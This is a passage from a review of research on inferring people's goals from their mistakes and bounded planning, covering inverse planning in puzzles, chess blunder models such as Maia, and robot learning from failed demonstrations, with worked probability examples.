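In the gem puzzle, SIPS was 73% accurate at the three-quarter mark when its model of the agent was correct. Accuracy fell to 53% when the agents had much smaller search budgets, averaging eight possibilities instead of 38, and to 58% when they followed the Boltzmann rule. It rose to 80% for optimal agents and to 90% for agents that judged distance better, so a wrong model did less harm when the agent was more competent than the model assumed. Accuracy was lowest, at 43%, for block-stacking agents that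 judged their progress by a very crude rule.

Five people also played both games, completing 30 rounds each. SIPS identified their goals 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% in block words. This is the most direct evidence that the method works on people, and one reviewer raised their score slightly because of it. Another reviewer asked whether the players had made any mistakes or had just planned well. The paper gives only one accuracy figure for each game, so readers can't tell.

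Another reviewer questioned the planner itself. They asked what the "failures" that end a search represent, and said that having the right shape isn't enough to justify a distribution. They also doubted that adding randomness to A* makes it find poor plans quickly, as a hurried person would, since it might just go round in circles. These objections matter less for inferring goals than for explaining how people think, because an observer only needs a model that makes roughly the same mistakes as people.

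### Adding confused goals and slips

The bounded planner always does what it planned, so it never accidentally drops a block or takes an extra step. Alanqary and colleagues added two more sources of error to the model. At each step, the agent has a small chance of confusing its goal with a similar one, such as a scrambled version of the word it wants to spell, and the same chance of correcting an earlier confusion. It also has a small chance of taking a random action instead of the planned one. The observer still uses SIPS, but each guess now includes the original goal, the goal the agent currently has in mind and its plan.

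The researchers tested this model in two experiments, each with 16 animations. Some showed an agent that made no mistakes, and each of the others focused on one kind of mistake. The researchers removed one source of error from the model at a time and compared the results with people's judgements to find out which parts mattered. They also tested the Boltzmann rule.

The first experiment used the gem puzzle and left out confused goals, since people are unlikely to mix up a red gem and a blue one. Alanqary and colleagues analysed the answers of 18 people. In one animation, the agent wants the red gem and wastes a key on the first of two doors. Participants recognised the goal as soon as the door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. The full model also inferred the red gem at that point, while the Boltzmann model shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the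 only one the agent could still reach without a key.

Across all 16 animations, the full model's estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average judgements, the highest of any version. It did best on both kinds of planning mistake, those that ruined the agent's chances of reaching its goal and those that only forced it to turn back. But when the agent's only mistakes were a few false steps, the full model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model and the version that left out planning mistakes. Perhaps it too often inferred a change of plan where people saw a misstep. Those two models did much worse than the full model on planning mistakes.

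The second experiment used block words, with 27 people in the analysis. The full model again had the highest overall correlation, at 0.86. It was clearly best when the agent misspelled its word, but other versions did slightly better on planning mistakes and on slips. The Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on planning mistakes here. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this was because the agent needed only one or two moves to correct its mistake, and an observer can easily mistake such a short detour for a slip.

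Models that lacked the right kind of error fitted people's judgements best when they assumed a lot of randomness. In block words, the full model fitted best with a 5% chance of a slip at each step. Versions without confused goals or without planning mistakes fitted best with a 20% chance, the highest value tested. In the gem puzzle, the Boltzmann model fitted best with a β of 0.125, also the most extreme value tested. At that setting, an action is only 13% more likely than one that is worse by a whole unit, so the model treated the agents as almost random, when in fact they were short-sighted and not random at all.

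These experiments show that people allow for several kinds of mistake when they judge someone's goal, but the situations were simple. There were only a few possible goals, participants knew all of them, and the agent knew the whole maze. A real person who opened the wrong door might not have planned far enough ahead, or might not have known there was another door behind it. An observer could infer which gem the person wanted in either case, but would have to help differently, by suggesting a better plan in the first case or pointing out the other door in the second.

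### More goals than anyone can list

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, gave participants no list of possible goals. Participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and typed guesses at the word being spelled, which could be any English word of three to eight letters. The blocks in each scene could spell between 145 and 807 words, and nobody keeps that many in mind and updates the probability of each one after every move.

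The researchers' model suggests words much as a phone's autocomplete does, using statistics about which letters tend to follow each other to generate a few words that the stacked letters might become. It then uses inverse planning to discard words that no longer make sense. If the blocks spell "ink", the model might suggest "pink". But if the builder then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the builder would have to take the T off again.

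One hundred people took part, and 50 of them saw each of the 16 scenes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's guesses and people's on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept, and it did best with two. A method that considered every possible word scored 0.31, and one that suggested words without checking them against the builder's actions scored between 0.30 and 0.32. These differences are small, and the guesses of two randomly chosen halves of the participants overlapped by only 0.44. The clearest evidence that people check their guesses came from scenes where the obvious word did not explain the builder's moves. In these scenes, people and the full model were considerably more accurate than the method that only suggested words.

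People were also slow to abandon a word they had thought of early. In one scene, the first few blocks suggested "atom" or "custom", and many participants stuck with these words after they had become poor guesses.

This experiment provides little evidence about failed attempts, because the researchers did not design the scenes around mistakes. If anything, it suggests that people don't imagine other people's thinking in much detail. The model matched people's guesses better when the builder had a larger search budget, and a simple search in all directions fitted slightly better than A*.

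Later systems use language models to suggest goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that guesses what someone is cooking from what they say and do, and asks a question when it is unsure enough to justify interrupting.

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) write goals as short computer programs, such as one that puts every utensil in a pot in order of size. They use a model that can interpret images to generate possible programs, and a planner to calculate how sensible the person's actions would have been if each program were the goal. After a single demonstration, this method's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of methods that used such a model without the planner's checks.

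The system can consider a huge range of goals, but it gives zero probability to any goal that the demonstration did not achieve. If someone dropped a mug just short of a coaster, the robot could not conclude that they had meant to put the mug on the coaster. By contrast, 18-month-olds who watch an adult try and fail to pull a dumbbell apart can infer that the adult meant to pull it apart.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

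A person may plan carefully in one situation and barely at all in another. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to capture this in two video games. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway.

Their algorithm learns a single reward function for each game but several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps. In the highway game, the policies covered between 12 steps (2.4 seconds) and 24 steps (4.8 seconds). They account for later rewards only through a learned estimate. The algorithm then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. Near a car, it gave more weight to the short-sighted policies in the road-crossing game and to the far-sighted ones in the highway game.

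Kim and colleagues tested how often people took the action that each method predicted as most likely, using rounds that had not been used to fit the methods.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead without limit | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Looks ahead a fixed number of steps | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Foresight depends on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copies people's actions, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

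Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved predictions of people's actions, but simply copying their behavior still predicted them better, although copying doesn't reveal what they want. Allowing for limited foresight also made little difference to the inferred rewards, which is a bigger problem for goal inference. The new method's rewards correlated with those from the method with unlimited foresight at about 0.75 in the road-crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. On average, two runs of the same method agreed only slightly better.

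This may be because the players mostly succeeded at what they were trying to do. Limited foresight matters most to an observer when it leads people away from their goals, as in the gem puzzle. The inferred foresight is also hard to check. It correlated weakly with questionnaire scores for anxiety and impulsiveness, and in the highway game, the measure of how foresight changed near other cars was not very consistent between runs.

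### Leaving things out of the plan

A planner can save effort by planning only a few steps ahead, or by planning to the end but ignoring most of the details of the world. The man who went for a newspaper may have planned his whole trip, including the walk home, without thinking about the lock on the door.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model this kind of error. A driver picks some of the objects on the road, forms a simplified picture that contains only those, and then drives as well as possible for the road in the picture. A good picture leads to good driving and contains few objects. Its value is the reward that the driver can really expect from relying on it, minus one for every object in it. Drivers also have habits of attention, so the model adds a bias for each type of object:

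P(picture) ∝ exp(value of the picture + bias towards the objects in it)

In Banerjee and colleagues' example, a car has to reach a goal worth 100 points. The driver loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. There are also two patches of ice, where the car has a 40% chance of sliding sideways. A fully attentive driver avoids both patches. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over the first patch but avoids the second, and one with a strong bias drives over both and risks sliding into the parked cars. Someone who has moved from southern California to North Dakota might have this kind of bias.

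The observer has to infer these biases from the driving. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and gave their algorithm 125 trips by each. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well but had more trouble with those about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that nearly every driver watches for parked cars, so a bias about them seldom affects what anyone does.

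They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who tends to overlook ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, as if the driver might enjoy it. It still could not reproduce the behaviour. The real driver crossed two of the ice patches about equally often, while the simulated copy mostly crossed one of them, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal.

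The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from real roads, where it recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. But Banerjee and colleagues did not test it on human drivers, and it works only if we already know what the driver wants. It also assumes that drivers choose what to notice at the start and never change that choice, whereas a real driver who felt the car slide would presumably start noticing ice.

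### Choosing a task that reveals someone's limits

A wasted key would be easier to interpret if the observer already knew how far ahead the person tends to plan. The observer could find this out by giving the person a task with a known goal, like the practice run with the toy boat. This works only if planning further ahead would change what the person does. In an empty room, for example, someone who plans one step ahead and someone who plans ten will both walk straight across.

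Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, looked for tasks that reveal more about how far ahead a player plans. In their game, the player chooses a path through a branching tree. Every point on the tree hides a reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4. The player can uncover any of these rewards before choosing, but each one uncovered deducts 1 from their total. The researchers simulated players who planned one, two or three levels ahead, then calculated how much an observer could expect to learn about a player's planning depth from five rounds on each tree.

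With two levels of branches, all the players behaved alike, so the observer's best guess about how far a player planned was right a third of the time, the same as chance. It was right 60% of the time with three levels and 72% with six.

Some players could remember only the last two rewards they had uncovered, while others could remember the last five. When the observer also had to infer how much a player could remember, the best tree depended on the player and on whether the observer wanted more information overall or more per click. Trees with five levels usually revealed the most overall, but trees with three often revealed more per click, which matters for human players because they may get bored.

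Dubey and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate, without the full calculation, how informative each tree would be. It ranked the trees correctly, but so did the simple rule that bigger trees are more informative. They expect their method to be more useful for tasks where size is a poorer guide. So far, they have tested it only on simulated players whose planning limits they set themselves.

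## What a lost game says about what the player wanted

In 2016, the Go champion Lee Sedol lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Stuart Russell used the match as an example on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). Lee presumably wanted to win but could not calculate the winning moves. An observer who assumed that he was perfectly rational would see him make losing moves and have to conclude that he wanted to lose. (The observer would then have some trouble explaining the game he won.)

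Russell proposes interpreting Lee's moves in light of what Lee was able to work out, and treating people's cognitive limits as a question for empirical psychology. Chess is a good place to study that question because players almost always want to win, computers can check how good each move was, and websites have recorded more than a billion games.

### Three observers of one blunder

Suppose a chess player has three possible moves. Move A looks best, but the opponent has a refutation, a reply that wins the game for the opponent several moves later. Move B wins, and move C loses at once. The player chooses A. Before the move, the observer put the odds that the player wanted to win rather than lose at 99 to 1.

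An observer who assumes perfect rationality expects anyone who wants to win to play B. The probability of A is then 0 for a player who wants to win and 0.5 for one who wants to lose and has no preference between A and C. Since 0.99 × 0 is 0, this observer is certain after seeing A once that the player wanted to lose.

A Boltzmann observer allows for random errors. For a player who wants to win, B is worth +1 and the other two moves are worth −1. For a player who wants to lose, the signs are reversed. With a β of 1, the probabilities of A are:

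P(A | wants to win) = exp(−1) ÷ (exp(1) + 2 × exp(−1)) = 0.368 ÷ 3.454 = 0.107

P(A | wants to lose) = exp(1) ÷ (exp(−1) + 2 × exp(1)) = 2.718 ÷ 5.804 = 0.468

The blunder is 4.4 times as likely from someone who wants to lose as from someone who wants to win, so the odds that the player wanted to win fall from 99 to 1 to about 22 to 1. This observer still thinks the player wanted to win, but three more such blunders would lower the probability to 21%. Each winning move, B, would multiply the odds by 12, but a beginner who keeps missing those moves will look to this observer like someone trying to lose.

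A limited-foresight observer considers what the player could see. Suppose the player notices the refutation one time in five and otherwise judges moves by how they look. A player who wants to win plays B if they notice the refutation and A if they don't, so they play A with probability 0.8. A player who wants to lose and notices the refutation knows that A and C both lose, and picks A half the time. If they don't notice it, they think A is strong and play C. They therefore play A with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

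For this observer, the blunder is eight times as likely from someone who wants to win. The odds rise to 792 to 1.

| Observer | P(A) if the player wants to win | P(A) if the player wants to lose | Probability of wanting to win after one blunder | After four blunders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.107 | 0.468 | 96% | 21% |
| Limited foresight | 0.8 | 0.1 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

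The Boltzmann observer goes wrong because it uses the true value of A, while the player chose A for how good it looked. No choice of β fixes this. Whenever β is above zero, the model makes A more likely from a player who wants to lose than from one who wants to win, and when β is zero, the move carries no information about the player's goal.

### What the calculation assumes

The limited-foresight result depends most on how often the player notices the refutation, so the same blunder can suggest that a beginner wants to win but that a grandmaster wants to lose. If the player notices it with probability p, the blunder favours "wants to win" by a factor of 2(1 − p) ÷ p. This factor is 8 when p is 0.2, but it falls to 1 when p is two-thirds. For an expert who would notice the refutation nine times in ten, the blunder favours "wants to lose" by 4.5 to 1, about the same as for the Boltzmann observer.

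The result also assumes that A looks better than B. If they looked equally good, a player who wanted to win and missed the refutation would choose A only half the time, and the factor would fall from 8 to 4. A winning move may look bad if it begins with a large loss. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Huys and colleagues (2012) in which large losses could stop people from searching further along a line of play. If B starts by giving up the queen, many players may never reach the moves that justify it.

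Move C matters because it gives a player who wants to lose an easy way to do it. Someone bribed to lose might avoid C because it would reveal their intent. If such a player chose A whenever they noticed the refutation and B otherwise, the factor would again be 4.

Finally, the limited-foresight observer does not allow for slips. In this model, a player who wants to win never chooses C, so if such a player chose it by accident, the observer would become certain that they wanted to lose. If one move in 100 were random instead, "wants to lose" would still be the better explanation of C, by nearly 3 to 1, because avoiding C takes no foresight. Russell similarly relies on obvious choices to argue that the former world champion Garry Kasparov wanted to win.

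### How often people blunder

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with no more than six pieces, which computers have solved completely. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data contained 24.6 million decisions in these positions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 from international tournaments.

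A simple rule fitted both groups fairly well. Amateurs were about 15 times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder, and tournament players were about 100 times as likely. In the worked example, a β of 1 makes B only 7.4 times as likely as A. To match the data, β would have to be about 1.35 for amateurs and 2.3 for tournament players, but these values would make the Boltzmann observer's conclusions worse, because three blunders by an amateur, or two by a tournament player, would be enough to overturn the prior. The figures are rough because they come from endgames and the amateurs mostly played very fast, but a better estimate of how often players blunder doesn't help an observer who is wrong about why they blunder.

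Anderson and colleagues found that blunders depended more on the position than on the player's skill. Most amateurs have chess ratings between roughly 1000 and 2000, and a few of the best players in the world are rated above 2700. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of the available moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. In a few common positions, stronger players even blundered more often than weaker ones. An observer therefore can't tell from a player's rating alone how likely they are to miss a refutation.

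A blunder is also harder to recognise if most of the opponent's possible replies would not exploit it, and Anderson and colleagues found that counting these replies helped predict blunders. This is roughly how A and C differ.

### Predicting a particular person's mistakes

Another approach is to train a model on millions of games to predict the moves people choose. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine neural networks, called Maia, each on 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band. The networks predicted the exact move between 46% and 53% of the time, and each did best on players close to the level it had trained on.

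McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after limiting how far ahead it could search. These versions matched only 33% to 41% of human moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the one that searched deepest was the best at predicting even fairly weak players. Limiting an engine's search makes it play worse without making it play like a beginner. An observer who models people as short-sighted also needs to know which moves they tend to consider and what looks good to them.

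A separate network predicted whether the next move would be a blunder, defined here as a move that cut the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. It was right 71.7% of the time on a set of positions in which half the moves were blunders. When it wasn't given the players' ratings, the clock and other details of the game, it was right 67.7% of the time.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the original's nine networks with one that covers every level. It gave higher probabilities than the original to the moves people played, and the improvement was greatest for errors and blunders. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves on a test where Maia-2 predicted 52.0% and the original 51.6%.

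Nearly everyone in these networks' training games wanted to win, so the probability Maia-3 assigns to A for a player of a given rating is a reasonable estimate of P(A | wants to win). The observer could use it instead of guessing how often such players notice the refutation. But the observer would still need a planner to estimate P(A | wants to lose), because very few players in those games were trying to lose and the networks have no separate reward function to reverse.

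How we should read a blunder also depends on how much time the player had left. Maia-3's training data left out moves made after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept those moves and gave their network the time remaining and the pace of recent moves. When players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered in 11.6% of positions, and the network blundered in 11.4%. The network's rate fell to 9.0% when it was given the same positions with a comfortable amount of time, so the difference came from the clock.

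If an expert would normally notice the refutation nine times in ten, the blunder is 4.5 to 1 evidence that they wanted to lose. If they have only a few seconds left and would notice it just half the time, the same blunder is 2 to 1 evidence that they wanted to win.

Earlier moves are also informative. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) found that a network given the last 20 moves was 5.2 percentage points more accurate than one given only the current position, and that adding the clock raised accuracy by another 2.4 points. This is a reason to be careful about counting several blunders in the same game separately, since they may all follow from one mistake, like the four steps the woman took after leaving the lift.

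### Estimating a search budget from games

The networks predict mistakes without explaining them. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead estimates how much a person searches before acting. In one example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out but stays the same length, the agent goes to the blue star. The Boltzmann rule can't explain this change, because the true values of the two routes haven't changed.

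In their model, the person draws a search budget for each decision, and the observer adds up the possibilities:

P(action | state) = the sum, over every budget n, of P(n) × P(action | state, reward function, n)

The observer then looks for the reward function and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most probable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly chose the distribution of budgets for their bounded planner themselves, whereas Jacob and colleagues learn it from behaviour. Running a new search for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use search methods that can stop at any point and give their best answer so far. A single long search then also provides the answers for all the shorter ones.

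They first simulated five agents, with budgets from 1 to 20 steps, in mazes with five exits. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and its estimates of β barely differed between the most and least far-sighted agents. Jacob and colleagues suggest that their method's remaining errors came from its estimates of how much the agents valued each exit, which are the estimates that matter most to an observer who mainly wants to know the goal.

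For chess, they trained a network to imitate human moves and added a search with a limited budget of positions to examine. They then estimated the budgets from a smaller set of about 75,000 moves. Budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in slower games, as one would expect if budgets measure how much people think.

Search improved prediction only slightly, however, from 42.1% accuracy with no search to 43.6% with a fixed budget of 100 and 44.2% with budgets estimated for each rating group. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The search used by Jacob and colleagues keeps the final choice close to the moves the imitation network predicts, which may be why it helped.

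The limited-foresight observer could use budgets estimated in this way to judge how likely a player is to notice a refutation. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) cites an estimate by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) that people playing another board game look four to six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and that experts look further. If the same were true in chess, most players would miss a refutation that takes eight moves to become clear.

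But Jacob and colleagues assume everyone in their chess data wants to win, so they estimate the budget from a known goal. The observer on the pond did something similar, using practice runs to learn what the woman believed about her remote control. An observer could estimate a player's budget from ordinary games, then apply it to a game the player might have thrown, as long as the player was trying equally hard in both.

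### When mistakes reveal more than correct moves

In the worked example, B would have been even stronger evidence than A that the player wanted to win, because the limited-foresight observer never expects B from someone who wants to lose. But the observer learns nothing about a player's goal from a correct move that people with different goals would all play. Suppose two players both want to win, but one also loves sacrificing pieces. If the best move is a quiet one and both players find it, the observer can't tell them apart. If they sometimes miss it, the one who loves sacrificing pieces will probably make more unsound sacrifices.

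*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied this effect with simulated people. In one test, a driver had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to work out which of four sets of preferences the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the other two cars under all four sets of preferences. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared enough about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake the car in front.

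After watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the observer gave the correct preferences a probability of about 25% on average (geometric mean), which is no better than guessing. The average was 44% for the driver who planned five steps ahead and 50% for the one who planned three. The observer knew how far ahead each driver planned.

Chan and colleagues also proved that perfectly rational behaviour can reveal nothing about the reward function while some irrational behaviour reveals all of it. They proved this for Boltzmann-rational people too. For example, suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and an observer wants to know by how much. A perfectly rational person chooses tea every time, however strong the preference. With a β of 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses tea 73% of the time if it is worth one unit more than coffee and 95% of the time if it is worth three units more,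 so an observer who sees enough choices can work out the difference.

Mistakes are not always this useful. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated problems. At some settings, seven of them made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did, but extreme settings often made it harder.

The observer also has to know what kind of mistake to expect. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated people with other biases as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because they couldn't see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer concluded that they valued the nearby reward almost as much as the larger one.

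An observer who knew that people were short-sighted often did much better than one who assumed random errors, even when the first observer misjudged how short-sighted they were. This suggests that a rough estimate of how often a chess player notices refutations may still be useful. But Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, partly because a real person's reward function isn't available to check the answer against. Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve this, since their answers may be biased too.

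## Learning when the observer is told that the attempt failed

Asking someone whether an attempt worked is easier than asking what they want. If the man on his doorstep says he didn't mean to lock himself out, the observer can rule out the tenant's goal of leaving the keys locked inside. In the gem puzzle, observers were not told that something had gone wrong and had to infer it from the agent's route.

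The man's answer doesn't reveal what he did want, or whether he lost hold of the door or forgot his keys. A ranking can reveal more because it distinguishes between failed attempts. Most research on using such labels comes from robotics, where people teach robots by demonstrating tasks and researchers have usually thrown away failed demonstrations.

### Three throws at a basket

Suppose a woman throws a ball at a basket in a room five metres square. Her first throw lands one metre to the left of the basket, her second one metre to the right, and her third one metre short. The observer can't see the basket and knows only where each throw landed and that it missed.

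On their own, these labels provide very little information. If the basket is 40 centimetres across, each miss rules out only the positions within 20 centimetres of where the ball landed. The three misses together rule out 1.5% of the floor.

The observer learns far more by assuming that she was aiming at the basket and that her errors were equally likely to go in any direction. The best guess is then the average of the three landing points, which is only 33 centimetres from the basket. (The misses in Meltzoff's button experiment surrounded their target in the same way.)

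But suppose all three throws land one metre short because the ball is heavier than she thinks. Their average is then a metre short too, and because the throws are tightly clustered, the observer would be confident of the wrong place. The labels help here because they rule out the middle of the cluster and show that her errors don't cancel out, but they don't show which direction the basket is from the cluster. If she throws harder next time, the observer can guess that the basket is further away.

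### Searching around the failures

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, assume that the person is attempting the task and tries to correct their failures. The parts of a movement that the person performs the same way every time are therefore probably right, while the parts they keep changing are probably wrong in every attempt. The range of those changes suggests what else to try.

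A person guides the robot's arm through the task, and the robot models how fast the arm moved at each position. An ordinary imitator would use the average speed. This robot instead uses a "donut" distribution, which Grollman and Billard introduced in *Donut as I do*:

D(speed) = 2 × N(speed; average, wide) − N(speed; average, narrow)

Each N is a bell curve centred on the average demonstrated speed. Subtracting the narrow curve from the wide one leaves a dip in the middle and a peak on either side. The depth of the dip depends on ε = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + V), where V measures how much the demonstrations vary. When the demonstrations agree, V and ε are 0, so the dip disappears and the robot copies the person. When V is 9, ε is 0.9, and the robot tries speeds well away from the average.

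*Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012) describes two tests of this method. The robot had to flip a foam block at the edge of a table so that it stood on end and, in a separate task, fire a ball from a catapult into a basket on the wall. It started with two failed human attempts at each task and received no score for its own attempts. On average, it succeeded after 4.2 attempts with the block and 6.7 with the catapult.

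When the researchers did score each attempt by how close it came, the robot did no better:

| Method, with scores | Attempts to flip the block | Attempts to hit the basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Varying the whole movement at random | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| People learning the task | 5.2 | 3.5 |

The averages come from only ten sets of demonstrations for the block and three for the catapult, so the differences between the two robot methods may be due to chance. But the donut method was much more consistent, probably because it concentrated on the parts of the movement that people kept changing.

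The robot did not infer anyone's intended goal. It kept trying until a person watching saw it succeed and stopped it. The infants who pulled the dumbbell apart had no one to signal when they had succeeded.

The donut can also steer the robot away from the right answer. If one throw is too weak and the next too strong, the average may be just right, but the donut gives it a low probability. Grollman and Billard accept this because they consider it a very strong assumption that failures are evenly spread around success. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes the original 2011 method as requiring a person to sort the failures into overshoots and undershoots. With that information, a robot could search between them.

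Failed attempts can also agree with each other, so a robot that used this method to learn from the Lunar Lander players would copy the errors they shared.

The method also worked less well when there were more settings to adjust. Grollman and Billard had six people search for the right combination of up to four settings, such as the speed and angle of a mini-golf shot, and then had a program continue the search from their failures. In one of the hardest versions, which had a single correct combination, avoiding the known failures shortened the search with three people's data, made almost no difference with one person's and lengthened it with two people's. In the worst case, it raised the average number of attempts from 13,000 to about 274,000.

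Overall, the best strategy was to search near the person's last attempt. People could see how each attempt had turned out, so their later attempts tended to be better. The program had only the settings they had tried, and a cluster of attempts might mean either that the person was getting close or that they had already tried everything there.

Failed human demonstrations can still be a useful starting point for learning. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard taught a robot to play ping-pong. It learned faster from failed human demonstrations than with a random strategy, especially when there were more dimensions to search.

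### Staying away from failed behaviour

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, use successful and failed demonstrations together. Their method describes behaviour by its features, such as how far a ball travels, and looks for a reward function that adds up these features with a weight on each. The textbook-length survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the objective, which in simplified notation is to maximise:

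H(policy) + the sum of w × z over all features − (λ ÷ 2) × the sum of w²

The policy's average features must also match those of the successful demonstrations. H is larger when the policy is more random, which makes the method less likely to learn habits that the demonstrations don't support. For each feature, z is the policy's average minus the failures' average, and w is the weight that the failures contribute to the reward function. The middle term therefore favours policies that differ from the failures, and the last term keeps the weights from growing too large.

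In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the best weight for each feature is w = z ÷ λ. The method starts with a large λ and lowers it step by step, so it learns mostly from successes at first and gives failures more influence later.

Suppose a robot is four metres from a basket. All the failed throws were made from this distance, and all the successful ones from two metres away. The failed throws travelled three metres on average, and the robot's own throws currently travel 3.1 metres. Then z is 0.1, and the failures give distance a weight of 0.1 if λ is 1, or 1 if λ is 0.1. The robot learns to throw further, which is correct. But if its throws travel 2.9 metres, z is −0.1, and the robot learns from the failures to throw less far. The formula rewards any difference from the failures, so the robot can determine the right direction only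 from what it has learned from the successes.

If the successful throws had also come from four metres away, the policy would have to match their average distance, which would fix z. By this formula, the failures could not then affect the best policy. Failures matter when they cover situations that the successes don't. That fits the results Shiarlis and colleagues report from simulated and real-robot data, where their method learned faster and generalised better than one that used only successes, especially when there were few successes.

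This method works without information about why an attempt failed or whether the person was trying to succeed. Shiarlis and colleagues point out that failing on purpose is sometimes easier than demonstrating success. A robot can learn what to avoid from a deliberate failure, but the donut method would give misleading results because it assumes that people were at least trying to succeed.

### Extrapolating from a ranking

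Brown and colleagues wanted a machine to do better than anyone it had watched. Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so it learns to be about as bad as they are. Their method, T-REX, looks for one that explains why some demonstrations rank above others:

P(B ranks above A) = exp(total reward of B) ÷ (exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B))

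A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and T-REX adjusts the network to make the observed rankings as probable as possible. The Boltzmann rule again gives the probabilities, but here it describes the comparison between two attempts rather than the choice of each action. T-REX therefore needs no model of why people fail, only the assumption that better attempts contain more of whatever the person wants. A separate program then learns by practice to collect as much of the reward as it can.

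A ranking of failed attempts can suggest the wrong goal. If three throws at the basket land three, two and one metres short, and the woman ranks them in that order from worst to best, a reward for longer throws fits her ranking perfectly. But a robot trained to maximise that reward would throw the ball far over the basket. A fourth throw that lands two metres too far would correct this if she ranked it below the throw that landed one metre short.

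Brown and colleagues tested their method, T-REX, on eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from a partly trained program and ranked them by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. They also tested T-REX with recordings of human beginners playing five games, and it beat the best human attempt in three.

| Game | Demonstrator | Best demonstration | T-REX |
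|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Program | 32 | 221 |
| Q*bert | Program | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | Program | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | Program | 13,235 | 0 |
| Video Pinball | Human beginners | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Human beginners | 2,600 | 0 |

In Space Invaders, the reward function was highest for a scene with no aliens left, although no demonstration had got that far. This resembles infants working out an ending nobody has shown them, except that the network seems to have responded mainly to the player's protective barriers.

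T-REX can score highly without having found the goal. Its reward function for Q*bert predicted the scores of better games poorly, but the program still scored highly because it had found a trick, luring an enemy over the edge, that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, the reward function gave more reward to long, close games. The games where T-REX failed completely involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives, where doing more of the same is a poor strategy.

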